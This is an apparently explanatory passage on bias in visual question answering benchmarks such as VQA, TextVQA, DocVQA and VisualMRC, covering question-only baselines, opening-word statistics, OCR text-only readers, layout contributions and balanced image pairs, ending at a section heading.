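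One way to reduce visual priming is to hide the image from the questioner. For the *Visual Dialog* (2016) dataset, two workers chatted about a COCO photograph. One saw only a one-line caption and asked questions to imagine the scene better, while the other saw the photograph and answered. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61.40% in the VQA dataset. The difference fits the visual priming explanation, though the questioners also had a different purpose and already knew about the main objects from the caption.

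Programs can predict some answers without the image. *Visual Dialog* tested programs that ranked 100 candidate answers to each question. One program compared the candidates with the answers to similar training questions, and it ranked the actual human answer first 35.93% of the time. When the program also looked for similar images, this fell to 33.13%.

Priors from the collection process can lower a model's accuracy on other data. Kafle and Kanan tested the winning system of the 2016 VQA competition, which had been trained on the 2015 dataset and a second collection, on TDIUC's object presence questions. It correctly answered 86.3% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 11.2% of those whose answer was "no". After they trained the same system on TDIUC, where the two answers are equally common, it scored 95.02% and 92.26%. The system was evidently capable of recognising whether an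 object was present, but its earlier training had done little to encourage this.

### Whether using a prior is a fault

A prior that reflects the world, such as yellow for bananas, is more useful than one that comes from how people chose their questions, such as the 98% "yes" for clocks. Bayes' rule helps to show why. For a yes/no question, it combines the prior with the evidence from the image as follows:

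$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid Q, V)}{P(\text{no} \mid Q, V)} = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid Q)}{P(\text{no} \mid Q)} \times \frac{P(V \mid \text{yes}, Q)}{P(V \mid \text{no}, Q)}$$

For "Is there a clock", the prior odds in the dataset are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1 in favour of "yes". Suppose the evidence in an image favours "no" by 20 to 1. A system that has learned the dataset's prior still ends up at about 2.5 to 1 in favour of "yes". For users whose pictures contain a clock half the time, the odds should be 20 to 1 in favour of "no", so the system gives the wrong answer even though it has read the image correctly. Its prior about bananas would mostly remain useful for these users.

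Several researchers defend using priors that reflect the world. Kervadec and colleagues argue that test sets with artificially changed answers favour models that are unsuitable for real use, because the changes don't follow real-world tendencies. They prefer to keep the natural imbalance in training and report accuracy on common and rare answers separately. Kafle and Kanan likewise warn that balancing every category would undermine real-world statistics. *GQA* uses a compromise that makes common answers less dominant within each group of questions but preserves the answers' order of frequency.

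Better vision may also reduce the reliance on priors, since under Bayes' rule strong evidence can outweigh them. Kervadec and colleagues gave a model human annotations of the objects in a picture instead of the picture itself. Its accuracy was almost the same for rare and common answers, while the accuracy of models that had to recognise the objects themselves fell sharply as the answers became rarer.

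Brown and colleagues take a stricter view of benchmarks. If a task is supposed to measure visual understanding, they count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut, whatever its source. Their definition includes the knowledge that lets a language model estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. They let the benchmark's designer decide whether to vary the answers, rewrite the question or accept the bias.

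These positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because one is about models and the other is about tests. A model that expects bananas to be yellow has learned something true, but a benchmark question whose answer is always "yellow" gives almost no information about whether the model can see. Such a question may also miss what people want to know, since someone who asks what colour a banana is may well be wondering whether it is ripe.

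For some priors, it is hard to tell whether they reflect the world or the dataset. Tennis is a common sport, but its 41% share of the answers to questions starting "What sport is" presumably has more to do with which photographs are in COCO. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh describe a model that answered "snow" to "What covers the ground?" for every image and was always right. Grass and leaves also cover the ground, but people asked this question only when they saw snow. They call such behaviour "in some sense 'correct'", because training rewards a model for learning the statistics of its dataset, including those that don't hold elsewhere.

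## Comparing TextVQA, DocVQA and VisualMRC by how their questions begin

TextVQA, DocVQA and VisualMRC all ask about text in images, so Tanaka and colleagues used the first two for comparison when they introduced the third. They looked at how the questions begin and at several other statistics:

| Measure | TextVQA | DocVQA | VisualMRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that open with "what" | 78.2% | 68.1% | 42.0% |
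| Questions that open with "what is the" | 22.9% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Unique questions | 80.7% | 72.3% | 96.3% |
| Unique answers | 51.74% | 64.29% | 91.82% |
| Average question length (tokens) | 8.12 | 9.49 | 10.55 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 1.51 | 2.43 | 9.53 |

A token here is a word or a punctuation mark. Tanaka and colleagues point to the variety of the question openings and also regard VisualMRC's long answers as useful for testing whether a system can understand and write language.

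They don't claim that answers in TextVQA and DocVQA are easier to guess, but a reader could easily infer this because a dataset in which nearly four in five questions start with the same word sounds repetitive.

### How easy the answers are to guess

The most common answer in TextVQA is "yes". Singh and colleagues found that always answering "yes" scored 4.48% on the validation set, while a question-only model scored 8.09%. The most common answer in DocVQA is "2", and Mathew and colleagues found that always giving the most common training answer scored 0.90%.

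The question-only model for the 2015 VQA dataset scored about 50%, roughly six times the score of the one for TextVQA. Yet questions in the 2015 dataset begin in more varied ways, since 38% have yes/no answers and few of those start with "what". Both datasets use the same scoring formula with ten human answers, so scoring doesn't explain the difference. People who see the images also score about the same on both, with 85.01% on TextVQA and 83.30% on the 2015 dataset.

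The DocVQA figure is weaker evidence than the TextVQA figure because it comes from always giving the same answer, which ignores the question. Mathew and colleagues didn't report a question-only model, which might have done better. The opening words alone can't help much, though. If the most common answer is right for only about 0.9% of all questions, no single answer can be right for more than about 1.5% of those that open with "what is the" (0.9 ÷ 0.582). A per-type prior baseline would therefore gain less than one point from this opening, which covers over half the dataset. Later words could help more, since someone asked for a page number can at least guess a small number.

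Singh and colleagues conclude from their baselines that TextVQA has no significant biases. That is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole, but guessing may still account for much of a weak model's score. Pythia, a leading VQA model of the time that saw the image but could not read text, scored 13.04% on the validation set. The best version of LoRRA, Singh and colleagues' own system, scored 26.56%. LoRRA adds OCR, software that converts text in an image into characters. The question-only model's score was 62% of Pythia's but only 30% of LoRRA's.

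Some language priors also remain within the "what" questions. In their supplementary material, Singh and colleagues note that LoRRA often answers questions about cities with "new york", as it did for "What city are the giants from?", where the correct answer was San Francisco. New York also has a team called the Giants, so general knowledge could have caused the same mistake. When asked which letter was on the blue part of a sign, LoRRA answered "g", the most common letter among its stored answers, instead of "a". These priors depend on the words "city" and "letter", which a count of first words leaves out.

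A low question-only score doesn't rule out other biases. *Making the V in Text-VQA Matter* (2023) argues that models trained only on TextVQA learn to read the text without paying enough attention to the rest of the image. A question-only model can't detect this problem because it isn't given the text in the image. The paper gives examples where models answered better after training on both TextVQA and a general VQA dataset. These illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

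### Answers taken from the image

Answers in TextVQA and DocVQA are hard to guess mainly because so many are possible. DocVQA's answers come word for word from the page, and TextVQA's come from text in the photograph, although workers could paraphrase that text or draw an inference from it. Someone who reads only the question "What is the date?" can infer that the answer is a date, but knowing the date on one letter helps very little in guessing the date on the next.

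Suppose every question in a benchmark is "What is the number on the shirt?" and the numbers from 1 to 99 are equally common answers. All the questions begin the same way, but a guesser would be right only about 1% of the time.

Many early VQA models chose their answers from a fixed list of common ones. The highest score that such a model could get if it always chose correctly shows how much answers repeat:

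| Dataset | Answers on the list | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 3,129 | 88.9% |
| TextVQA | 8,000 | 48.46% |
| DocVQA | 4,341 | 31.31% |

The DocVQA list contains every answer that occurs more than once in the training set, so for nearly seven in ten validation questions, the correct answer appeared at most once in training. Even a good knowledge of the dataset would give little chance of guessing these answers.

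The list also limited the question-only model for TextVQA, which could choose only from the 8,000 answers and so couldn't have scored more than 48.46%. A model that can write any answer has no such limit, and a current one could also use general knowledge. For example, a model that knows about sparkling wine might well guess "France" for the TextVQA question "What country is the brut from?" without seeing the bottle. General knowledge wouldn't help it guess a phone number or a licence plate, though.

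### How varied openings can add priors

VisualMRC's openings are more varied partly because it has more yes/no questions. "Is", "are", "can" and "do" open 9.6% of its questions between them. Tanaka and colleagues also counted the answers that begin with "yes" or "no":

| Dataset | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 4.90% | 0.97% | 83% |
| DocVQA | 0.12% | 0.15% | 44% |
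| VisualMRC | 10.04% | 2.67% | 79% |

In VisualMRC, about four in five yes/no answers are "yes", so always guessing "yes" to these questions would usually get the first word right. TextVQA leans even more towards "yes", but fewer than 6% of its answers are yes/no, compared with nearly 13% in VisualMRC. DocVQA has so few yes/no answers that guessing them would gain almost nothing. The yes/no questions make VisualMRC more varied but also add a prior that DocVQA largely avoids.

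There is a mathematical reason why a varied mix of openings gives a guesser more to work with. The amount by which a question's type *T* reduces the uncertainty about its answer *A* can't exceed the entropy of the types themselves:

$$H(A) - H(A \mid T) \le H(T)$$

If every question has the same opening, $H(T)$ is zero and the opening doesn't help a guesser. For the simplest division, into questions that open with "what" and all others, $H(T)$ is 0.76 bits for TextVQA, 0.90 for DocVQA and 0.98 for VisualMRC. These are upper limits on how much the opening can reduce uncertainty about the answer, and the actual reduction could be much smaller. Still, a more even mix of openings can be more useful to a guesser.

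New kinds of questions can add priors in other ways. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* introduced DUDE partly to offer more diverse questions than earlier document datasets, including some that the document doesn't answer. These unanswerable questions make up 12.74% of the dataset, and an empty answer to them gets full marks. A program that never answered anything would score about 13%, roughly 14 times the score of the most common answer on DocVQA. Unanswerable questions usefully test whether a system invents answers, but interpreting the total score requires accounting for their share.

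DUDE argues that its answers are hard to guess because it found few correlations between question types and answer types, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Its question types describe how the answer relates to the document, for instance whether it is copied from the text or missing, and its answer types are classes such as dates and colours. Weak correlations between such broad labels don't show that individual answers are hard to guess. For example, if every question about redacted sections had the answer "no", a guesser could learn that even if yes/no answers were spread evenly over the question types.

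### Question-only scores on VisualMRC

Tanaka and colleagues trained question-only models on VisualMRC, but their scores are hard to interpret. The best one, based on T5, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, scored 155.0 on CIDEr. This metric compares the word sequences in an answer with those in a human answer and gives distinctive sequences more weight. The model scored 318.6 when it also received the text of the page. Getting nearly half that score without the page might suggest that VisualMRC's answers are far easier to guess than TextVQA's.

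Much of that score probably comes from repeating the question, since many VisualMRC answers are full sentences. For the question "what is the percentage of roman catholics in cape verde?", the human answer is "the percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is 77.3%". A model given only the question can write the same sentence with the wrong percentage and match nine of the ten words.

The results of M4C, a model designed for questions about text in images, support this explanation. M4C received the question, the text and the visual features but scored only 98.6 on CIDEr. The question-only T5 model scored over 50% more. Tanaka and colleagues attribute M4C's poor results to its lack of comparable training in writing. CIDEr can't be a good measure of how often a model finds the right information if a model without the page scores so far above one with it. To measure guessing on VisualMRC, one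 would have to check only the part of each answer that the question doesn't already contain.

### What a skewed opening does show

The opening words of questions can show that a dataset covers a narrow range of requests, though they are weak evidence about guessing. Most DocVQA questions start with "what is the", and Mathew and colleagues found that the same questions about dates, titles and page numbers recur. This matters when choosing training data for a document assistant, because a system could become very good at finding labelled values and still fail at other tasks.

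The collection method probably contributed to this. Workers who must copy an answer from the page have little reason to ask for a count or a comparison, since the result often isn't printed there. Workers still asked a few such questions, including the one about the number of boxed illustrations. None of DocVQA's nine tags marks counting or comparison, so they can't be used to measure how rare these questions are.

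DUDE deliberately includes such questions, for example "how many text columns are there?" and "which page contains the largest table in the document?" In 2023, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which received only the text, generally scored below 25% on questions that required arithmetic, counting or comparison. A model with this weakness could easily score well on a dataset with few such questions.

Even for this purpose, however, the opening words are only a rough guide. All of these questions open with "what is the":

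| Question | Dataset | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| What is the license number? | TextVQA | Copying text |
| What is the lowest measurement on the cup? | TextVQA | Comparing four measurements |
| What is the difference between … (the hourly pay of two grades of operator)? | DUDE | Finding two wages and subtracting |
| What is the maximum percentage of the blue graph line on page 8? | DUDE | Reading a chart |

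If a large share of a dataset's questions begin with "what is the", a sample of them should be read. DocVQA's repeated questions confirm that its requests are narrow, but another dataset with the same share could have much more demanding questions.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Whether TextVQA or DocVQA looks more repetitive depends on how many opening words researchers count. TextVQA is more skewed by first word, with 78.2% of its questions starting with "what", compared with 68.1% in DocVQA. But DocVQA is far more skewed when the first three words are counted, because 58.2% of its questions start with "what is the", compared with 22.9% in TextVQA. About 85% of DocVQA's "what" questions continue with "is the", but only 29% of TextVQA's do. The rest of TextVQA's "what" questions often name the subject immediately, as in "what brand" or "what number".

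Different papers also publish different figures for the same dataset:

| Measure | Dataset's own paper | VisualMRC paper | DUDE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, question length | 7.18 | 8.12 | not given |
| DocVQA, question length | 8.12 | 9.49 | 8.34 |
| TextVQA, unique questions | 83.6% | 80.7% | not given |
| DocVQA, unique questions | 70.72% | 72.3% | 72.34% |
| TextVQA, unique answers | 49.2% | 51.74% | not given |
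| DocVQA, unique answers | 63.2% | 64.29% | 64.29% |
| DocVQA, answer length | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.11 |

Question lengths reported in different papers may not be comparable. The VisualMRC paper reports 10.55 tokens for its own questions, but the DUDE paper reports 9.38 for the same dataset. The DocVQA paper reports 8.12 for DocVQA and the VisualMRC paper reports 8.12 for TextVQA, but this match doesn't establish that the two datasets' questions are equally long.

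Tokenisation, the way a program divides text into units, probably explains most of the differences in length. Tanaka and colleagues used NLTK, a language-processing toolkit whose standard tokeniser counts a question mark as a separate token. That alone would add about one token to most questions, close to the difference for TextVQA.

The differences in the number of unique questions are harder to explain. Ignoring capital letters would lower the count, which could explain why Tanaka and colleagues found fewer unique questions in TextVQA than the original paper did, but not why they found more in DocVQA. Singh and colleagues also give two different counts in the same paper, 37,912 in the text and 23,184 in a chart caption.

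Dataset size also affects the percentage of unique questions. If people drew questions at random from the same 1,000 equally likely ones, about 79% would be distinct in a sample of 500, but only about 43% in a sample of 2,000. DocVQA has 50,000 questions and VisualMRC about 30,600, so size could explain part of the gap between them. VisualMRC workers also had to write three different questions for each image, while DocVQA workers could write up to ten.

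The share of unique answers also depends on their style. Two people who give the same year will write identical answers if they write only the year, but probably not if they write full sentences. VisualMRC's 91.82% share of unique answers therefore doesn't mean that its answers contain more varied information than DocVQA's.

Finally, the figures come from different parts of the data. Tanaka and colleagues calculated the answer statistics for TextVQA and DocVQA from the training and development sets only. Baselines also change with the split. Always answering "yes" scores 4.48% on TextVQA's validation set but 2.63% on its test set, whose images come from a different part of the source collection. DocVQA's splits are random, while VisualMRC puts different websites in its training and test sets. A random split makes it more likely that patterns learned in training will also hold in the test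 set.

### Opening counts in papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish counts of opening words for new datasets, and some draw strong conclusions from them. *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026) introduced 344 multiple-choice questions that combine Wikipedia images with facts from Wikidata, a public database. "Which" opens 46.5% of the questions and "what" opens 38.7%. Shbita, Li and Gentile write that the diversity of question types "ensures that the benchmark tests multiple capabilities". But these two words open 85% of the questions, and readers can learn little from them about which capabilities are tested. The paper also classifies the questions by the knowledge they require, such as locations, people or dates, and this is better evidence that the benchmark tests multiple capabilities.

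Shbita and colleagues tested 15 models, and the best scored 75.6%, while random choice among the four options would score 25%. They didn't publish results without the images, so it is unclear how much of that 51-point difference depends on seeing them. Human reviewers rejected questions that could be answered from the image alone, but a check for guessing would also have to find questions that a model could answer from the wording, the options and its general knowledge. One example in the paper is to name the city that hosts the temple in the image, with Byblos, Tripoli, Beirut and Sidon as the options. Someone who knows that Byblos is famous for its ancient ruins has a fair chance of guessing the correct answer, Byblos, without the picture.

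Nguyen, Dang and Nguyen (2025), in *Towards Signboard-Oriented Visual Question Answering*, are more cautious about "what". Their dataset has 25,573 questions about Vietnamese signboards. To count question words, they machine-translated the development set into English, detected the words with a program and checked the results by hand. They interpret the large share of "what" questions as a focus on extracting information such as names and numbers, which is plausible for signboards. Their suggestion that "where" questions depend on understanding where things are is less convincing, because a system could presumably answer one of their examples, "Where does this signboard lead to?", by reading a place name.

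The design of a chart can also make a dataset look more varied. *Text-VQA Aug* (2025) describes 72,490 automatically generated question-answer pairs and reports that 96.7% of the questions are unique. It charts the frequency of six question words using areas on a logarithmic scale. If the base is 10, a word that occurs in 10,000 questions gets only twice the area of one that occurs in 100.

*VisionTrap* (2025), which is about unanswerable questions, uses sunburst charts of the first two words of questions. For one group of images, the charts include unusual first words such as "Despite" and "His", and the paper infers that people ask a wider variety of questions about familiar, real-world scenes. The charts do show more varied wording, but a question that starts with "Despite" can still ask for something ordinary.

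Other recent papers also describe the answers. *A Video-grounded Dialogue Dataset and Metric for Event-driven Activities* (2025) charts the first three words of both questions and answers. Replies such as "yes, he did" and "no, he didn't" are among the most common answers, but the two charts are separate, so they don't show which answers go with which questions.

*Empowering Large Language Models with 3D Situation Awareness* (2025) links the openings of its questions about three-dimensional scenes to their answers. Like many other papers, it presents the distribution of openings as a sign of diversity. It also has a bar for each opening, such as "how", "is" or "where", divided by how often each answer occurs. The largest segment of a bar shows how often someone who knew only the opening could guess correctly.

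*ReasonVQA* (2025), which has nearly 4.2 million questions, charts their first four words but deals with bias separately. It adjusts the dataset over up to 20 rounds to distribute the answers within each group of questions more evenly. Its charts show a clearly more even distribution for the ten most common answers in the 20 largest groups, though a question-only model could still exploit patterns that the grouping misses.

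## Answering from the transcribed text instead of the image

A question-only model scored about 8% on TextVQA, so few of the answers can be guessed from the question alone. But a system may still answer without using the image itself, because a language model can search the text that OCR software has extracted from the image.

A text-only reader gets the question and the transcribed words, but not the pixels or the words' positions on the page, whereas a question-only model gets only the question. Terms like "language-only" and "blind" can refer to either. *LaTr* (Biten, Litman and colleagues, 2021), for example, calls a model "blind" although it receives the OCR text.

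Entropy shows how the two are related. As before, *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, and *O* is the OCR text:

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = \big[H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,O)\big] + \big[H(A \mid Q,O) - H(A \mid Q,V)\big]$$

The left side is all the information the image gives about the answer. The first bracket is the part kept in the transcript, and the second is the part found only in the rest of the image. Neither bracket can be negative, because the software computes *O* from *V*. If the first is large and the second is close to zero, the benchmark is hard to guess but easy to answer from a transcript. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which compares methods for extracting data from documents, describes the second bracket in practical terms when it says that a stronger language model cannot reconstruct evidence that the transcription has removed.

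Precautions against guessing mostly address answering from the question alone. For *HakushoBench*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2026) collected questions about charts and tables in Japanese government reports. They told the question writers to avoid questions that could be answered without seeing the image, and they excluded yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A reader with only the transcribed text could still answer some of the questions, since 422 of the 2,053 images are tables.

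### Text-only readers on DocVQA

Because DocVQA's answers come word for word from the page, a good transcript should contain most of them. Mathew and colleagues ran commercial OCR software on the pages and joined the words from top left to bottom right. The joined text contained the answer to 85.64% of the validation questions. That figure is somewhat too high because it counts answers that match only part of a longer word, such as "2" in "2020". When the answer had to match whole OCR words in sequence, the figure was 76.37%.

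These are upper bounds for a system that copies its answer from the transcript and always picks the right words. Picking a word at random scored 0.52%, as one would expect on pages averaging 183 words.

Mathew and colleagues then tested BERT, a language model that had learned from large amounts of ordinary text. It received the question and the OCR string and had to mark where the answer starts and ends. They compared it with LoRRA and M4C:

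| Model | Input besides the question | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRRA | OCR words, image features | 7.63% |
| M4C, original version | OCR words with position and appearance, detected objects | 18.75% |
| M4C, best version | The same without the objects, but with more OCR words | 24.81% |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD only | OCR text | 38.26% |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD and DocVQA | OCR text | 55.77% |
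| People | The page | 94.36% |

A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about written passages, and never on DocVQA itself, did better on DocVQA than every model with visual features. This shows that in 2020 the ability to read helped much more on DocVQA than the visual features in use at the time. It doesn't show that the look of a page is useless, because BERT had far more language training than its rivals.

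BERT made some mistakes that one would expect from a system that cannot see the page. When asked for the underlined heading just above a table, it answered "total aneurism", which combines words from the table. M4C gave the correct heading, "indications for implantation". A plain transcript does not preserve the underlining or the position of the heading.

### What layout and appearance add on VisualMRC

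Tanaka and colleagues measured the contribution of layout more directly by adding it to the same language models step by step. They started with T5 and BART, which received only the question and the OCR text. They then inserted a label before each region of the page, such as "caption" or "list", attached the region's type to every word in it, and finally added each word's position and appearance. The scores are on CIDEr, which also gives credit for repeating the question:

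| Information given to the model | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Question and OCR text | 318.6 | 278.3 |
| + region labels | 321.0 | 293.7 |
| + region type of each word | 320.7 | 296.0 |
| + position | 325.2 | 296.3 |
| + appearance | 335.1 | 302.8 |

For T5, all the visual information together added 16.5 points. The OCR text had added 163.6 points to the question-only score, about ten times as much.

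The average combines very different results for different parts of the page. Tanaka and colleagues found that their full model outperformed text-only T5 by only 12.8 points on questions about ordinary paragraphs, but by 54.6 on questions about captions and 79.5 on those about text inside charts and tables. For example, when asked for the percentage of Roman Catholics in Cape Verde, text-only T5 answered "less than 1 percent", a figure from elsewhere on the page, while the full model found 77.3% in the table.

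Even the text-only models used some information about layout. In the main experiment, people had marked the regions of each page, so the models received the words in a sensible order. In a more realistic test, a program detected the regions, and text-only T5 scored 297.6, compared with 284.3 without any region detection. Tanaka and colleagues explain that their OCR software put words in the wrong order on complicated pages, such as those with several columns. A text-only model can therefore fail on a question that it could have answered from a well-ordered transcript.

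### Sorting TextVQA questions by what they need

Biten and colleagues examined word order, layout and vision separately on TextVQA. Their model, LaTr, is based on T5 and can also take the position of each OCR word and a set of image features. To teach it about layout, they hid words on about 64 million document pages and trained it to restore them from the surrounding words and their positions. They then trained and tested versions with different inputs:

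| Input besides the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.18% |
| Image features only | 11.74% |
| OCR words in random order | 41.77% |
| OCR words in reading order | 50.37% |
| + positions | 51.22% |
| + positions and training on document pages | 57.38% |
| + image features | 58.03% |

The last step, giving the model the image itself, added only 0.65 points. The version without image features would have beaten the best earlier system, which scored 54.71%.

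From these results, Biten and colleagues divide the questions into four categories. They estimate that an unordered collection of words is enough for over 40% of questions, including the roughly 11% that the model answered from the question alone. About another 10% also need the words in order, and at least 7% need their positions in the image. Questions in the last category need the text, the layout and the image together, and they conclude that at least 60% of the questions fall outside it.

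The categories are useful, but the percentages are rough. They were calculated from differences between accuracy scores, without anyone sorting the questions by hand, and some correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. The 7% for layout also includes whatever else the model learned from training on 64 million pages, since adding positions without that training raised accuracy by less than one point. The remaining 40% do not all need the image, since Biten and colleagues list OCR errors among the main causes of LaTr's failures.

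The image features may also have added little because they came from a network trained to classify photographs, and Biten and colleagues kept nearly all of that network fixed while training LaTr. Better features might have helped more. Transcript quality certainly mattered, since switching to newer OCR software raised the score of a version without the document training from 44.06% to 52.29%.

In an interview with CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, Biten compared the result to a person solving the task "with their eyes closed 60% of the time". The comparison leaves out the OCR software, which processed the image, so a closer one would be a person with closed eyes and a helper who reads every sign aloud.

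### Shortcut or task

Whether answering from the transcribed text alone is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. One view is that it tests reading. Mathew and colleagues told workers to ask questions that the text in the image could answer, and they describe the result as extractive question answering, in which a system copies its answer from a given text. Someone who wants the date of a letter doesn't care whether the system saw the letterhead. A text-only system also changes its answer when the text on the page changes, unlike a system that relies on a language prior.

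The other answer is that a visual benchmark should require vision. Mathew and colleagues also wanted systems to use layout, tick boxes, fonts and diagrams, and a high text-only score suggests that many questions don't require these. Biten and colleagues believe that image features matter for questions about text in scenes, but that current benchmarks don't reflect this. They propose showing annotators each question with only the words and their positions, and dropping the questions they can still answer. This would better test whether systems can combine text with vision, but it would remove many of the questions people ask about signs and documents, making the benchmark a worse test of everyday usefulness.

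Some successes are shortcuts under either view. One TextVQA question asks for the number on the rear of a white car, and the image contains only two numbers, so a model that can't recognize a car still has an even chance of answering correctly. TextVQA images have about 12 OCR words on average, which makes this kind of elimination much easier than on a DocVQA page with 183. Biten and colleagues also noticed that LaTr and M4C usually answered "10:10" when asked for the time on a watch with hands. Sellers often display watches set to that time, and the models had learned this pattern instead of how to read the hands.

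### Text, images or both in newer models

Large language models raised the text-only scores considerably. Borchmann (2024), in *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding*, tested versions of GPT-4 on DocVQA. The text-only versions scored between 77.5 and 79.5 on a measure that gives partial credit for small spelling differences. A version with vision scored 84.6 from the page image and 87.4 when it also received the OCR text. The type of evidence made a large difference:

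| GPT-4 version | Free text | Form | Table or list | Figure or image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (32K) | 86.2 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 51.8 |
| Image only (Turbo) | 82.8 | 88.8 | 83.4 | 76.5 |
| Image and text (Turbo) | 87.1 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 77.4 |

On free text, the text-only version beat the image-only version, but on figures it was almost 25 points behind. The text-only scores may be slightly inflated. Borchmann found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised them by up to 3.8 points, which could mean that DocVQA was in the models' training data. Borchmann calls the evidence inconclusive, however.

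Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, made a cleaner comparison by giving the same four models the same pages in different forms. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller model from each family. When the models received only the pages with the evidence, their average accuracy was:

| Document collection | OCR text | Page images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
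| MMLongBench-Doc (reports, papers, manuals) | 56.4% | 65.9% | 65.5% |
| A company's support articles | 61.1% | 70.8% | 73.1% |

Models scored higher with images than with transcribed text on both collections, but OCR errors may explain part of the gap. The OCR software missed nearly a fifth of the words on one public set of scanned forms. Depending on the model and the collection, 19% to 25% of questions were answered correctly from only one of the two formats.

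The support articles also show that judging by eye whether a question needs the image is unreliable. Annotators had labelled 93.6% of the questions as requiring visual evidence, either alone or combined with text, yet the models got 61.1% of all questions right from text alone. Even if they got all of the remaining 6.4% right, they must have correctly answered about 58% of the questions labelled as needing visual evidence without seeing the image. Much of the evidence in a screenshot is presumably text that OCR can extract.

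The wording of a question can give some indication of whether it needs text or images, even when it doesn't give away the answer. Pottanigari and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose between the two from the words of the question alone. On new documents, its choices led to 66.2% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for always using text and 67.7% for always using images.

A transcript can help even a model that has the page image. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that adding OCR text to page images raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points on their document benchmark. Providing enlarged crops of the evidence instead of the text produced most of the same gain, but drawing boxes around the evidence on the full page produced none. When the evidence was in a chart or figure, the added text made no difference or lowered accuracy.

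### Checking where the answer is

Another way to test a document system is to ask it to point to its evidence. In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) combined existing datasets, including DocVQA and VisualMRC, into a benchmark for this. To find the evidence for a known answer, they covered each paragraph, table or picture in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability a vision-language model assigned to the answer. They chose the element with the largest effect and discarded unclear cases.

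They then asked models for both an answer and a box around the evidence. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the reference box was at least half of the area the two covered together. These are results for the DocVQA questions, with the box score combining missed and superfluous boxes:

| Model | Answer accuracy | Box score (F1) | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 64.2% | 1.0 | 0.4% |
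| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7% | 14.6 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.9% | 41.8 | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on DocAttriBench | 61.9% | 75.3 | 44.1% |

Even Qwen3-VL-32B gave a correct box for fewer than half of its correct answers. *ARIAL*, a 2025 paper on document systems, reports a similar gap for an earlier system, DLaVA, which scored 85.9 for its DocVQA answers and 46.2 for their locations, though the two scores are on different scales.

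However, a wrong box is weak evidence that a model guessed. The model may read the right line but produce inaccurate coordinates, and a tight box around one number in a large table would fail because the reference box covers the whole table. Training on the benchmark raised the smaller Qwen model's box score by about 61 points but lowered its answer accuracy by almost six, so locating the evidence and answering the question are at least partly separate skills.

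Covering the evidence tests more directly whether a model uses it. De Grandis and colleagues did this with InternVL2.5-8B, which had played no part in choosing the regions. On DocVQA, covering the chosen region reduced the probability of each piece of the correct answer to about 36% of its previous value on average, while covering a random region of the same size reduced it to about 82%. The model therefore relied considerably on the right part of the page, although models of this family were very poor at drawing a box around it.

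## Balanced pairs of images in VQA v2

Another way to test whether a model uses the image is to ask it the same question about two similar images that have different correct answers. The question and its two images form a balanced pair. A model that guesses from the question alone gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. Researchers first built such pairs from clip art, and then from photographs for VQA v2.

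### Editing clip-art scenes

Zhang and colleagues used the yes/no questions about clip-art scenes from the 2015 dataset, because a worker can rearrange a clip-art scene with a mouse. They showed workers a scene and its question and asked them to alter the scene until the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky.

Workers had to change the scene as little as possible. They were to try a new facial expression or pose first, then move objects, and add or remove objects only as a last resort. The question also had to make sense for the changed scene. To change the answer to "Is the woman sitting on a couch?" from "yes" to "no", a worker could make the woman stand up but couldn't delete her. For 2,137 of 17,760 scenes, workers reported that the clip-art library didn't allow a suitable change.

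A question-only network that had scored 78.90% on the original test set scored 65.98% on the balanced one. When Zhang and colleagues also trained it on balanced data, it scored 63.33%, slightly less than always answering "no" (63.85%). They compared it with two models that received the scene. One used a description of the whole scene, and the other concentrated on the objects named in the question. The last column shows how often a model was right about both scenes in a pair:

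| Model | Training data | Original test | Balanced test | Both scenes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | Original | 78.90 | 65.98 | 0 |
| Whole scene | Original | 78.49 | 65.89 | 3.20 |
| Named objects | Original | 79.20 | 68.08 | 9.84 |
| Question-only | Balanced | 60.80 | 63.33 | 0 |
| Whole scene | Balanced | 69.19 | 71.03 | 23.13 |
| Named objects | Balanced | 72.80 | 74.65 | 34.73 |

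On the original test, the three models trained on the original data scored within a point of each other, and the two that received the scene seem to have gained almost nothing from it. The pair scores confirm this. Tossing a coin for each scene would get both right 25% of the time, so a score of 3.20% means the model nearly always gave the same answer to both scenes. Balanced training helped a great deal, but the whole-scene model still scored slightly below 25%.

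The question-only model scored 63% to 66% on the balanced test, well above the 50% one might expect. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) nevertheless describes blind guessing on this dataset as only slightly better than 50%. Zhang and colleagues explain the higher scores by noting that VQA scoring gives partial credit when annotators disagree. The test set also wasn't perfectly balanced. About 20% of its questions had no true counterpart, either because nobody could alter the scene or because most of the ten annotators didn't give the answer the worker had intended.

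### Finding a second photograph

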